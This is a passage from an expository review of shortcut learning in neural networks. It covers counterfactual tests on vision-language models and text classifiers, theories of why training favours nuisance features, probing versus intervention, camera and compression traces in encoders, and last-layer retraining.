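- **It never reaches the model.** Many models shrink a picture before processing it. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, found that blurring full-size pictures had almost no measurable effect on three such models, because the shrinking removed most of the blur. The same blur applied after shrinking had a clear effect. A careless analyst would have concluded that the models were insensitive to blur.

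Vankadaru and DuTell also show how to check that a change in the answer comes from the intended part of the picture. They used pictures that contradict expectations, such as one of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured how strongly each of 11 models preferred "eagle" to "parrot", then turned either the eagle or the rest of the picture grey. In ten models, the preference fell more when the eagle was grey than when the rest was. Greying an equally large area elsewhere had almost no effect, so the size of the greyed area can't explain the result.

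### Text classifiers

A counterfactual test needs a suspected nuisance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for suspects in text. They used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes superficial cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
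2. Statistical tests keep the cues that are correlated with a label, and a separate part of the data has to confirm the correlation. Ten cues remained.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a cue while preserving the correct label. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the label.
4. The classifier counts as using the cue if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

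BERT used nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. Word overlap had the largest effect. In sentence pairs that share more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 15 points. When an example contained several cues, the edit removed them all, so overlap alone accounts for at most 15 points.

BERT and RoBERTa learned the task from the same data, but three cues affected BERT and had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. In one of these cues, the first sentence contains a word such as "is" or "there" and the second contains "no" or "none". Edits to the same 78 examples lowered BERT's probability of "contradicts" by about seven percentage points and barely changed RoBERTa's. The correlations in a dataset therefore don't determine which cues a model will use.

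Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar conclusion from the cue with the strongest correlation, which is "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction are ten times higher when this cue is present, yet neither model passed the test for using it. This evidence is much weaker because only 27 edited examples were available, and the estimated effect, about seven points, was as large as for some cues that did pass.

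People checked 100 edits and found that 98 had removed the cue and 94 had preserved the label. Most of the failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely". Ravuru and Srivastava also tested words such as "superb", which correlate with a positive verdict in film reviews because they express it. Rewriting the reviews without these words but with the same verdict hardly changed BERT's answers. None of the 13 cues tested met the procedure's criterion for reliance, so it doesn't find reliance everywhere.

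It also can't show by itself which cues are nuisances. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, all ten cues passed for both models, including mentions of race and religion, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

### Edited pictures of familiar things

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. In ordinary photographs, the kind of animal predicts the number of legs almost perfectly, so a model can answer "How many legs does this animal have?" by counting or by recalling how many legs that kind of animal usually has. The signal (the visible legs) and the nuisance variable (the kind of animal) almost always agree, so several groups have edited pictures to separate them.

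Vo and colleagues added legs to animals, stripes to logos and rows to game boards, among other changes, and asked neutrally worded questions. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, made similar edits but made the test harder by reminding the model of the usual fact before asking. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with small counts so that difficulty in counting would matter less, and asked people the same questions.

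| Test | Who answered | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
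| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The tests use different pictures and questions, so the rows don't measure progress over time. Within *CounterCount*, the ranking on ordinary pictures was misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the 16 models on those pictures, but on edited ones it was well behind Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model with public weights, which reached 64.6%.

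When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the familiar answer. In *CounterCount*, they gave the usual number for 39% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11%. For Vo and colleagues' pictures, 76% of all answers were the familiar one. Their test is harder to interpret because people with limited time scored only about 45% to 96% on it, so some of the models' errors may come from details that are hard to see.

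Both groups also changed the surroundings and left the counted parts intact, which tests reliance on the nuisance more directly. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose by 21 points and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, including the rest of the animal, and accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. The blur may not have hidden the animal's identity, since a leg alone can show what kind of animal it is. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture.

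A model that scores low on edited pictures may still be able to count. Wang and colleagues showed models other pictures with correct answers before asking the question. Sixteen such examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open model, by 27.2 points on edited pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the format of the answer, accuracy should have risen about equally on both. Vo and colleagues had found that examples didn't help, but they used different models and pictures. Wang and colleagues also balanced the answers in their examples so that copying a frequent answer wouldn't help, and in their experiments small models gained much less than large ones.

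Other remedies had modest effects in *CounterCount*. Warning the models that some pictures were altered added 4.3 points. Letting them reason before answering added 3.8 points for the four open models tested this way. The main results, including those for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, come from models with reasoning switched off, so they may understate what these models can do.

Vankadaru and DuTell tested the newer commercial models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on pictures such as the pirate with the eagle. When the researchers cropped the picture to the unexpected object, the models gave the answer that matched the picture 83% to 91% of the time. With a random crop of the same size, which could leave the object out, they did so 30% to 51% of the time. These models therefore use the object when it fills the picture, but the crop also removes most of the scene that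 suggests the familiar answer.

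## Why does training favour one predictive feature over another?

In the example of cows and camels, shape and background predict the label equally well, but a trained network can still rely mostly on one of them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The background may be more available than the shape, because grass fills much of a photograph and even a small patch reveals its colour, whereas recognising a cow's outline requires combining edges from many places.

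### Simplicity bias

An earlier explanation was simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. Researchers had used it to explain why large networks generalise well instead of memorising their training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that this bias can also do harm. In their example of telling white swans from bears, colour works for nearly every picture but fails on polar bears, while shape works almost perfectly but requires a more complex rule.

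One measure of a feature's simplicity is the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as possible using only that feature. A single cut is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of all negative ones, but it takes four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

In one experiment, each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to determine the label. One coordinate was simple, and the values of the other 49 fell into five bands. Shuffling the simple coordinate between examples reduced the trained networks to chance accuracy, while shuffling all 49 others did not change their answers.

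Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple coordinate, limiting it to at most 95% accuracy, and paired it with seven-band coordinates that still allowed 100%. The networks continued to use only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers removed that coordinate, the same networks learned the seven-band ones and scored 100%, so neither the networks' size nor the amount of data had prevented them from learning these before.

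The results were similar for pictures that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles. These datasets are artificial. Counting linear pieces also doesn't distinguish between two features that each need a single cut, so a large patch of colour and a small one could be equally simple by this measure.

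### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could set the two properties independently. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the nuisance and z_c for the signal. Each number follows a bell curve with variance 1 around yμ. A larger μ moves the two classes further apart, so the number's sign matches the label more often. For example, μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%. The model receives a list of 100 numbers,

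x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplification α sets a feature's availability. Doubling α_s makes the nuisance a larger part of the input without changing what it reveals about the label.

The two features were also correlated among examples with the same label, so even an optimal classifier could make some use of the nuisance. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias, which is a model's reliance on the nuisance minus that of the optimal classifier. ("Shortcut" is the usual name in this literature for a nuisance that a model finds easy to exploit.)

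When the signal and the nuisance both had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied too much on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they relied too much on the nuisance even when it was less predictive. When the nuisance had a predictivity of 85% and 64 times the signal's amplification, this bias grew as the researchers added layers. Linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce the bias.

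The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the larger object, even when that object's colour was less predictive.

More realistic evidence comes from Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. As the background became more predictive in the training data, ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Accuracy on these pictures rose when Hermann and colleagues made the birds larger, removed patches of the background or removed its colour.

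Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. By their measure, a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. A nuisance with 70% predictivity (μ = 0.52) therefore outweighs a signal with 90% predictivity (μ = 1.28) once the nuisance's amplification exceeds about 2.4 times the signal's. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any amplification. These results assume that examples lie close to their class average, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

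### How a shortcut gets a head start

The first training step of a linear model shows how predictivity and availability combine. If all weights start at zero, each weight changes in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a signal of strength β_c that always matches the label and a nuisance of strength β_s that matches it with probability α. The averages are β_c and β_s(2α − 1), so the nuisance's weight grows faster if

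β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

This is also the paper's condition for the shortcut to dominate, and behaviour in its simulations changed at that boundary. To dominate, a nuisance that matches the label 90% of the time has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the signal, and one that matches it 60% of the time has to be more than five times as strong.

Training can also favour a nuisance because the signal is harder to compute. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for inputs of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label, so a network has to combine them. The third value, the nuisance, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining values are random.

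Here the signal determines the label completely, so the best possible classifier would ignore the nuisance. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It learns by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step to reduce the loss on a fresh batch of examples. Training goes through three phases:

1. In each hidden unit, the weight on the nuisance quickly takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on, the two reinforce each other.
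2. The nuisance weights grow exponentially. The signal weights also grow, but the additional push they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. The nuisance is correlated with the label by itself, while the signal is useful only to a unit that already combines the first two values.
3. The network now classifies most examples correctly by using the nuisance. These examples have little loss left and contribute little to the next steps. Growth of the nuisance weights slows down, and growth of the signal weights almost stops.

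LaBonte and Muthukumar compare this with training on the same task without a nuisance. By the time a network trained without the nuisance would have learned XOR, the accuracy of the network trained with it approaches 100% on examples where the nuisance matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't, as d increases.

The proof assumes error-free labels, a small random initialization, a sufficiently wide network and large batches. It also requires exceptions to become rarer as d grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. If λ stays constant instead, the nuisance weights tend to stop growing when the network's confidence in the nuisance matches the nuisance's reliability, such as 90% when one example in ten is an exception. The exceptions still contribute to learning at that point, so the network can go on to learn the signal.

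In an idealised calculation for a single unit, the signal then grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the signal would need several times as many steps to catch up at 1%. In simulations of the full network with enough exceptions, some units learned the signal while others kept the nuisance. This may be why retraining only the last layer can help.

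### Why further training may not correct it

An early lead can persist through later training even when a linear model could solve the task using one feature that perfectly predicts the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input has 300 coordinates. The second coordinate is the signal and always equals the label, +1 or −1. The first is a nuisance that matches the label's sign 90% of the time and has ten times the signal's magnitude. The other 298 are random noise.

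The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples until it classified all of them correctly and the loss was around one billionth. On test data where the nuisance matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. A classifier that used only the second coordinate would have scored 100% on both the training and test data.

An example's margin is its label, +1 or −1, times the model's output. A correct answer has a positive margin, which is larger when the model is more confident. Cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so it keeps falling as the margin grows. If a linear rule can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on this loss eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

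A weight of 1 on the signal alone gives a margin of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the nuisance gives the same margin with a hundredth of the squared weight, but only on examples where the nuisance matches the label. The model can classify the exceptions by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues construct weights that add up the exceptions' noise vectors. With d coordinates, these weights raise the exceptions' margins roughly in proportion to d, but change the margins of other examples only in proportion to √d.

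The maximum-margin classifier provably relies more on the nuisance than on the signal when fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, there are enough noise coordinates for the number of exceptions, and the nuisance's magnitude is large enough. Memorised noise doesn't help with new examples, so accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. In the experiment it was about 30%, compared with about 90% on the other examples. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

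Under the same conditions on model size, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin uses only the signal. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that discourage margins above a certain size. On Waterbirds, four such losses raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of label and nuisance from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, they raised it from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. Each figure is an average of only two training runs. The results support the argument that the loss contributes to the problem, but much of the error remained.

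### Shortcuts as the directions that a network learns fastest

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that large margins are not the only cause. The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on example x′ changes the output for x. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays constant during training, so one can divide the training labels into independent components along the kernel's eigenvectors. Lim and colleagues treat the corresponding functions of the input, called eigenfunctions, as the network's features.

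Each component has an eigenvalue κ that determines how fast the network learns it. With squared-error loss and learning rate η, the fraction of the error that remains after time t is

e^(−ηκt).

If one component's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the second component still has 63% of its error when the first has only 1% left.

For their main results, Lim and colleagues assume a linear network and examples that form round clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. Directions towards clusters with more examples then have larger eigenvalues, if the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin. In a biased dataset, most examples belong to clusters where the nuisance matches the label, so the network learns the features of those clusters first.

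These clusters also have more influence after training. When the centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of a cluster is, apart from its sign,

w = πm / (σ² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that cows on grass make up 45% of the examples and cows on sand 5%, with m = 1 for both. If σ² = 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of more than six. If σ² = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, so the larger cluster has only a small advantage.

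Lim and colleagues found that larger clusters have more influence on the trained model because of variation within classes. Hermann and colleagues' theory assumed very little of this variation, which helps explain why they found no bias in linear networks.

Lim and colleagues also show that a very strong penalty on output size makes a linear network trained with cross-entropy converge to the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error. That boundary can still favour the larger clusters, even though the penalty keeps the margins small. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem about equal margins. In Puli and colleagues' example, one coordinate reproduces the label exactly, so a linear model can give every example the same margin, but this may be impossible when examples vary within clusters.

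Lim and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet-18 by measuring how closely different labellings of Waterbirds and of a celebrity-face dataset aligned with the kernel's leading eigenvectors. The shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels, but some advantage was to be expected because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions. A cleaner test used a small ReLU network and handwritten digits with a coloured patch in the corner. Alignment with the shortcut label increased as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. Lim and colleagues caution that moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so the feature a network learns fastest may not dominate at the end of training.

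### More data and different optimisers

The amount of training data can change which feature a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of a model and the corrections needed where its predictions are poor. For N examples, the expected cost to minimise is

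L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its imperfect predictions.

Suppose that a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Encoding the labels with the background rule takes an extra 0.47 bits per label, so its total description is shorter only up to about 1,900 examples. If the background were right more often, it would take more data for the shape rule to give the shorter description. This may be why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept using a feature with 95% accuracy even though they had enough data to learn the better features in isolation.

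The theory also predicts that too much data can be harmful. If a complicated nuisance lowers the loss further, as the background does when the shape is sometimes unclear, a network with enough data will learn it too. When Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits with misleading colours and with watermarks specific to each environment, the networks changed features in the predicted order.

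The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, on images containing a handwritten digit and a single misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its bias towards dominant features made it concentrate on the digit. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned the digit alongside the pixel.

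### A contest between 37 features of text

An experiment from August 2026 tested which features language models learn when two features are equally predictive. It used 37 binary features, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, contains code, sounds confident, or makes a false claim. In each comparison, two features agreed perfectly in the training data. For instance, one class contained Spanish passages with code and the other contained English passages without code. The researcher then tested the classifier on the two missing combinations, Spanish without code and English with code, to see whether it had learned the language or the presence of code.

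The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. Each pair could also be combined the other way round, in this example as English code and Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. The main experiments used the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The researcher either fine-tuned the whole model to name the class or trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over the passage.

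The result of a contest between two features was the average log-odds that the classifier followed one rather than the other on the missing combinations. The researcher gave each feature a single number, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths approximated the result, as with chess ratings. To test the method, the researcher estimated the strengths without one pair's result and then predicted it.

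| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation of strengths with those in other models | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Average gain from making the losing feature more intense | 3.7 nats | 0.22 nats |

The other models in the third row had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and that comparison used 100 pairs. The language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and both are visible throughout a text. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Even making every sentence of a passage an obvious lie seldom changed the winner, since clear contests typically had margins of 5 to 20 nats. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B strengthened all of these safety-related features, especially harmful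 advice.

The researcher designed the experiments and wrote the report, while AI systems did most of the work. The researcher didn't review the code in detail. They thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, and put the chance that the overall account was right at around 80%. They were most concerned about the automatically generated passages, only some of which they had checked.

For probes, a short calculation explains much of the ranking. Let u_A be the change in the average activations when feature A switches on, and u_B the same for feature B. If the two effects simply add up, the training classes differ by u_A + u_B, and a strongly regularised probe scores texts approximately along that direction. A text with A but not B lies (u_A − u_B)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

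½(u_A − u_B)·(u_A + u_B) = ½(|u_A|² − |u_B|²).

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more. This is close to availability as amplification, except that the feature's size in the model's activations matters instead of its size in the input. Fine-tuning can change the activations, and the feature ranking it produced correlated only 0.63 with the ranking from probes. For example, a single planted word can matter more to a fine-tuned model than its small effect on the average activations would suggest.

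Fine-tuned classifiers and probes differed in the same way when the prompt named the intended feature, for instance by asking the model to classify a passage only by how many specific figures it contained. In most contests, the instruction moved fine-tuned classifiers towards the named feature, although some of the strongest features had less influence. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it worked even when the named feature was lying. Probes barely changed because the instruction hardly affected the activations they used, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it.

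Reversing the correlation sometimes changed which feature was learned. Fine-tuning learned mood when one class was confident and happy and the other hedged and sad, but learned confidence when one class was confident and sad and the other hedged and happy. Assigning each feature a single strength can't explain this. The calculation for probes gives the same score when the correlation is reversed, which fits the finding that such changes occurred almost only in fine-tuning.

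The favoured feature changed more often when the two features had overlapping effects on the activations, but for some overlapping pairs it stayed the same, and the researcher found no conclusive explanation. A fine-tuned model may learn what confident and happy texts have in common, which no longer separates the classes once the correlation is reversed. Chance also plays a part when two features are about equally strong. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which of them the model favoured, and about 40% of fine-tuning runs on such pairs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label.

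## Does a model rely on every nuisance it encodes?

A model encodes a nuisance if we can read the nuisance out of the model's representation, and relies on it if changing the nuisance alone changes the output. A model can encode a nuisance without relying on it, because its later layers can ignore part of what its earlier layers compute.

### A readable nuisance with zero weight

Suppose a network turns each photograph into two numbers, z = (s, n). The shape s is +1 for a cow-like outline and −1 for a camel-like one, and the background n is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The output layer computes the score

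w_s·s + w_n·n

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. With weights (1, 0), the score is simply s. A probe trained on the representation can recover the background without error by reading off n. But moving a cow from grass to sand changes z from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and leaves the score at 1.

A second network could have the same representation but the weights (0, 1), and it would rely completely on the background. Every probe would give identical results for the two networks, however much data it had, because a probe takes only z as input and the networks differ only in how they use z. Testing for reliance therefore requires an intervention, such as changing the background and checking whether the answer changes.

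Inspecting the weights is enough in this example only because each coordinate has a clear meaning. If the network stored s + n and s − n instead, both coordinates would change with the background, but an output layer with weights (½, ½) would still compute s because n cancels out.

A model can also rely on a nuisance that its representation doesn't encode. In the earlier example with frame numbers, the classifier's answer was statistically independent of the background but changed whenever the background did. If a representation consisted only of that answer, no probe could recover the background from it.

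### Camera and compression traces

Vision encoders are networks that turn pictures into representations for other programs to search or classify. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 of them encode how a photograph was taken and processed. Both leave traces in the pixels that people often can't see. Using the representations from some encoders trained on captions, a linear probe could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy.

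In August 2026, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, investigated where this sensitivity comes from. They used two measures:

- **Metadata prediction** is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the metadata from the representation. For compression, the researchers assign JPEG settings to pictures at random, so that the objects in a picture give no clue to its setting.
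- **Semantic distraction** is the effect of the metadata on recognising objects. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test picture according to the training pictures with the most similar representations. In one condition, training pictures of the correct class have the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all others have a different one. The other condition reverses this. Distraction is the absolute difference in accuracy between the two conditions.

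For cameras, the researchers used 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken with a smartphone and the other with an older digital camera. The task is to find a photograph's partner in a collection. Distraction is the difference in success between collections where the wrong candidates come from the same type of camera as the query photograph and collections where the wrong candidates come from the other type.

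Metadata prediction measures whether a model encodes a nuisance. Semantic distraction comes closer to testing whether the model relies on it, because the researchers change the JPEG settings but not the objects. However, it tests a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses every direction in the representation that affects similarity. The encoder's own output layer, if it has one, might ignore some of those directions.

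In the main experiment, Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 JPEG quality levels with two ways of storing colour into 22 settings. They randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0%, the setting is unrelated to the class. At p = 100%, the setting narrows the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45, so a network still needs information about the object to identify the class.

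They then trained a ResNet-50 at each of several values of p:

- Metadata prediction for JPEG settings was close to chance at p = 0 and rose with p. At p = 0 it was also lower than for a network trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that ImageNet has a weak correlation of this kind already.
- Semantic distraction rose with p too.
- Accuracy on the original test pictures barely changed at low p and dropped more and more at high p.
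- Accuracy rose with p when the researchers compressed the test pictures according to the same scheme as the training pictures.

The last two results show again that reliance on a nuisance can stay hidden when the test data has the same correlation as the training data. The network also became better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture, although only compression had been linked to the classes. It had apparently learned to use low-level traces in general.

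Probes on different layers show how an encoded nuisance can go unused. In all the ResNet-50 networks tested this way, JPEG settings were easy to read after the first two of five blocks of layers. They became harder to read in the deepest blocks of the network trained on the original ImageNet, but even easier to read in the network trained with a strong correlation.

### Where the two measures diverge

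Stojnić and colleagues also studied encoders trained on captions, using pictures from the web that still carried their camera data. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Topic and camera data were associated, since photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers measured this association with Cramér's V, which is 0 for independent variables and 1 for a perfect association. They then selected three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each, with values of 0.396, 0.255 (a random sample) and 0.166.

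Semantic distraction was consistently higher after training on the set with the strongest association, and tended to be lower after training on the set with the weakest. The researchers called the results for metadata prediction "less conclusive", so an analyst who used only probes could have missed the effect.

The two measures also diverged when the researchers tried to reduce the sensitivity. During training, they randomly changed or removed colours and blurred pictures. After training, they added a linear layer, trained adversarially to make JPEG settings harder for a classifier to predict. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet.

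| | No mitigation | During training | After training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata prediction, JPEG (chance: 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Metadata prediction, resizing (chance: 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Semantic distraction, JPEG (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Semantic distraction, resizing (points) | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Semantic distraction, camera type (points) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
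| Accuracy at recognising objects | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Both methods reduced distraction from JPEG settings by almost 90%, while the probe kept about 40% of its advantage over chance. The settings were still readable but had little influence on which object the classifier recognised. The linear layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced distraction from resizing and camera type.

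Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.7 points, but accuracy on unusual pictures improved in many cases. For instance, the changes during training raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. The added layer sometimes lowered accuracy for encoders that had not been very sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network encodes both signal and nuisance, retraining its output layer may correct its reliance on the nuisance without changing the representation. In the two-number example, an output layer trained on natural photographs gives shape and background equal weight, because they predict the label equally well. Retraining it on photographs with randomised backgrounds reduces the background's weight to zero.

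Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea on real networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, with backgrounds that matched the birds 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst group (the combination of label and nuisance it classified least accurately) was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%. A second network, trained only on matching birds and backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the worst group and 94% with grey backgrounds. Both networks could recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds changed some of their predictions.

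The researchers then discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. They also applied the method to photographs of celebrities (CelebA), sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and online comments (CivilComments).

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
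| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In 2022 these results were about as good as those of the best methods that retrained the whole network. The average fell because it weights each group by its frequency in the training data, where the nuisance is helpful.

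The Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures that joined an easy half, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder half. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the easy half and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the harder half when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the correlation in training was 99% instead of perfect, a new last layer could recover the vehicles too. Shah and colleagues found networks that ignored the vehicles, but they had trained those networks on a perfect correlation, the least favourable case.

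Some researchers had reported that last-layer retraining helped even when the data for the new last layer seemed as imbalanced as the original training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the two datasets separately. Retraining clearly helped only when the last-layer data were better balanced than the original training data, and it made the network worse when they were less balanced. The earlier gains came mainly from hidden improvements in balance, such as giving more weight to examples the original network had got wrong.

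This finding shows that retraining is limited without suitable data, but it also supports the claim about representations. In these experiments, retraining only the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on equally balanced data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9. The representation learned from imbalanced data was therefore nearly as useful as one learned from balanced data.

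There is also evidence that the retrained last layer still uses the nuisance. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured this directly on pictures that joined a digit, the nuisance, to a photograph of an object. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another picture and recorded how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total change after ordinary training, 81.6% after retraining the last layer, and 95.6% in a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative.

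Chew and Wang attribute the remaining reliance to averaging each feature over the whole picture just before the last layer. A feature may respond to the digit in one place and to the object in another, and the average mixes the two responses. If the last layer receives only the sum s + n, no weight can separate shape from background. When Chew and Wang replaced the average with a learned weighting of locations and retrained it together with the last layer, the object's share rose to 95.2%.

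*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) also reports that, on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve accuracy on the worst group but "remains susceptible to spurious correlations". Better worst-group accuracy shows that the network relies less on the nuisance, but the network may still rely on it to some extent.

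### Removing a direction and measuring the change

Analysts can also intervene on a network's internal activations instead of its input. If a concept corresponds to a direction v of length 1, they can remove it by replacing z with

z′ = z − (v·z)v

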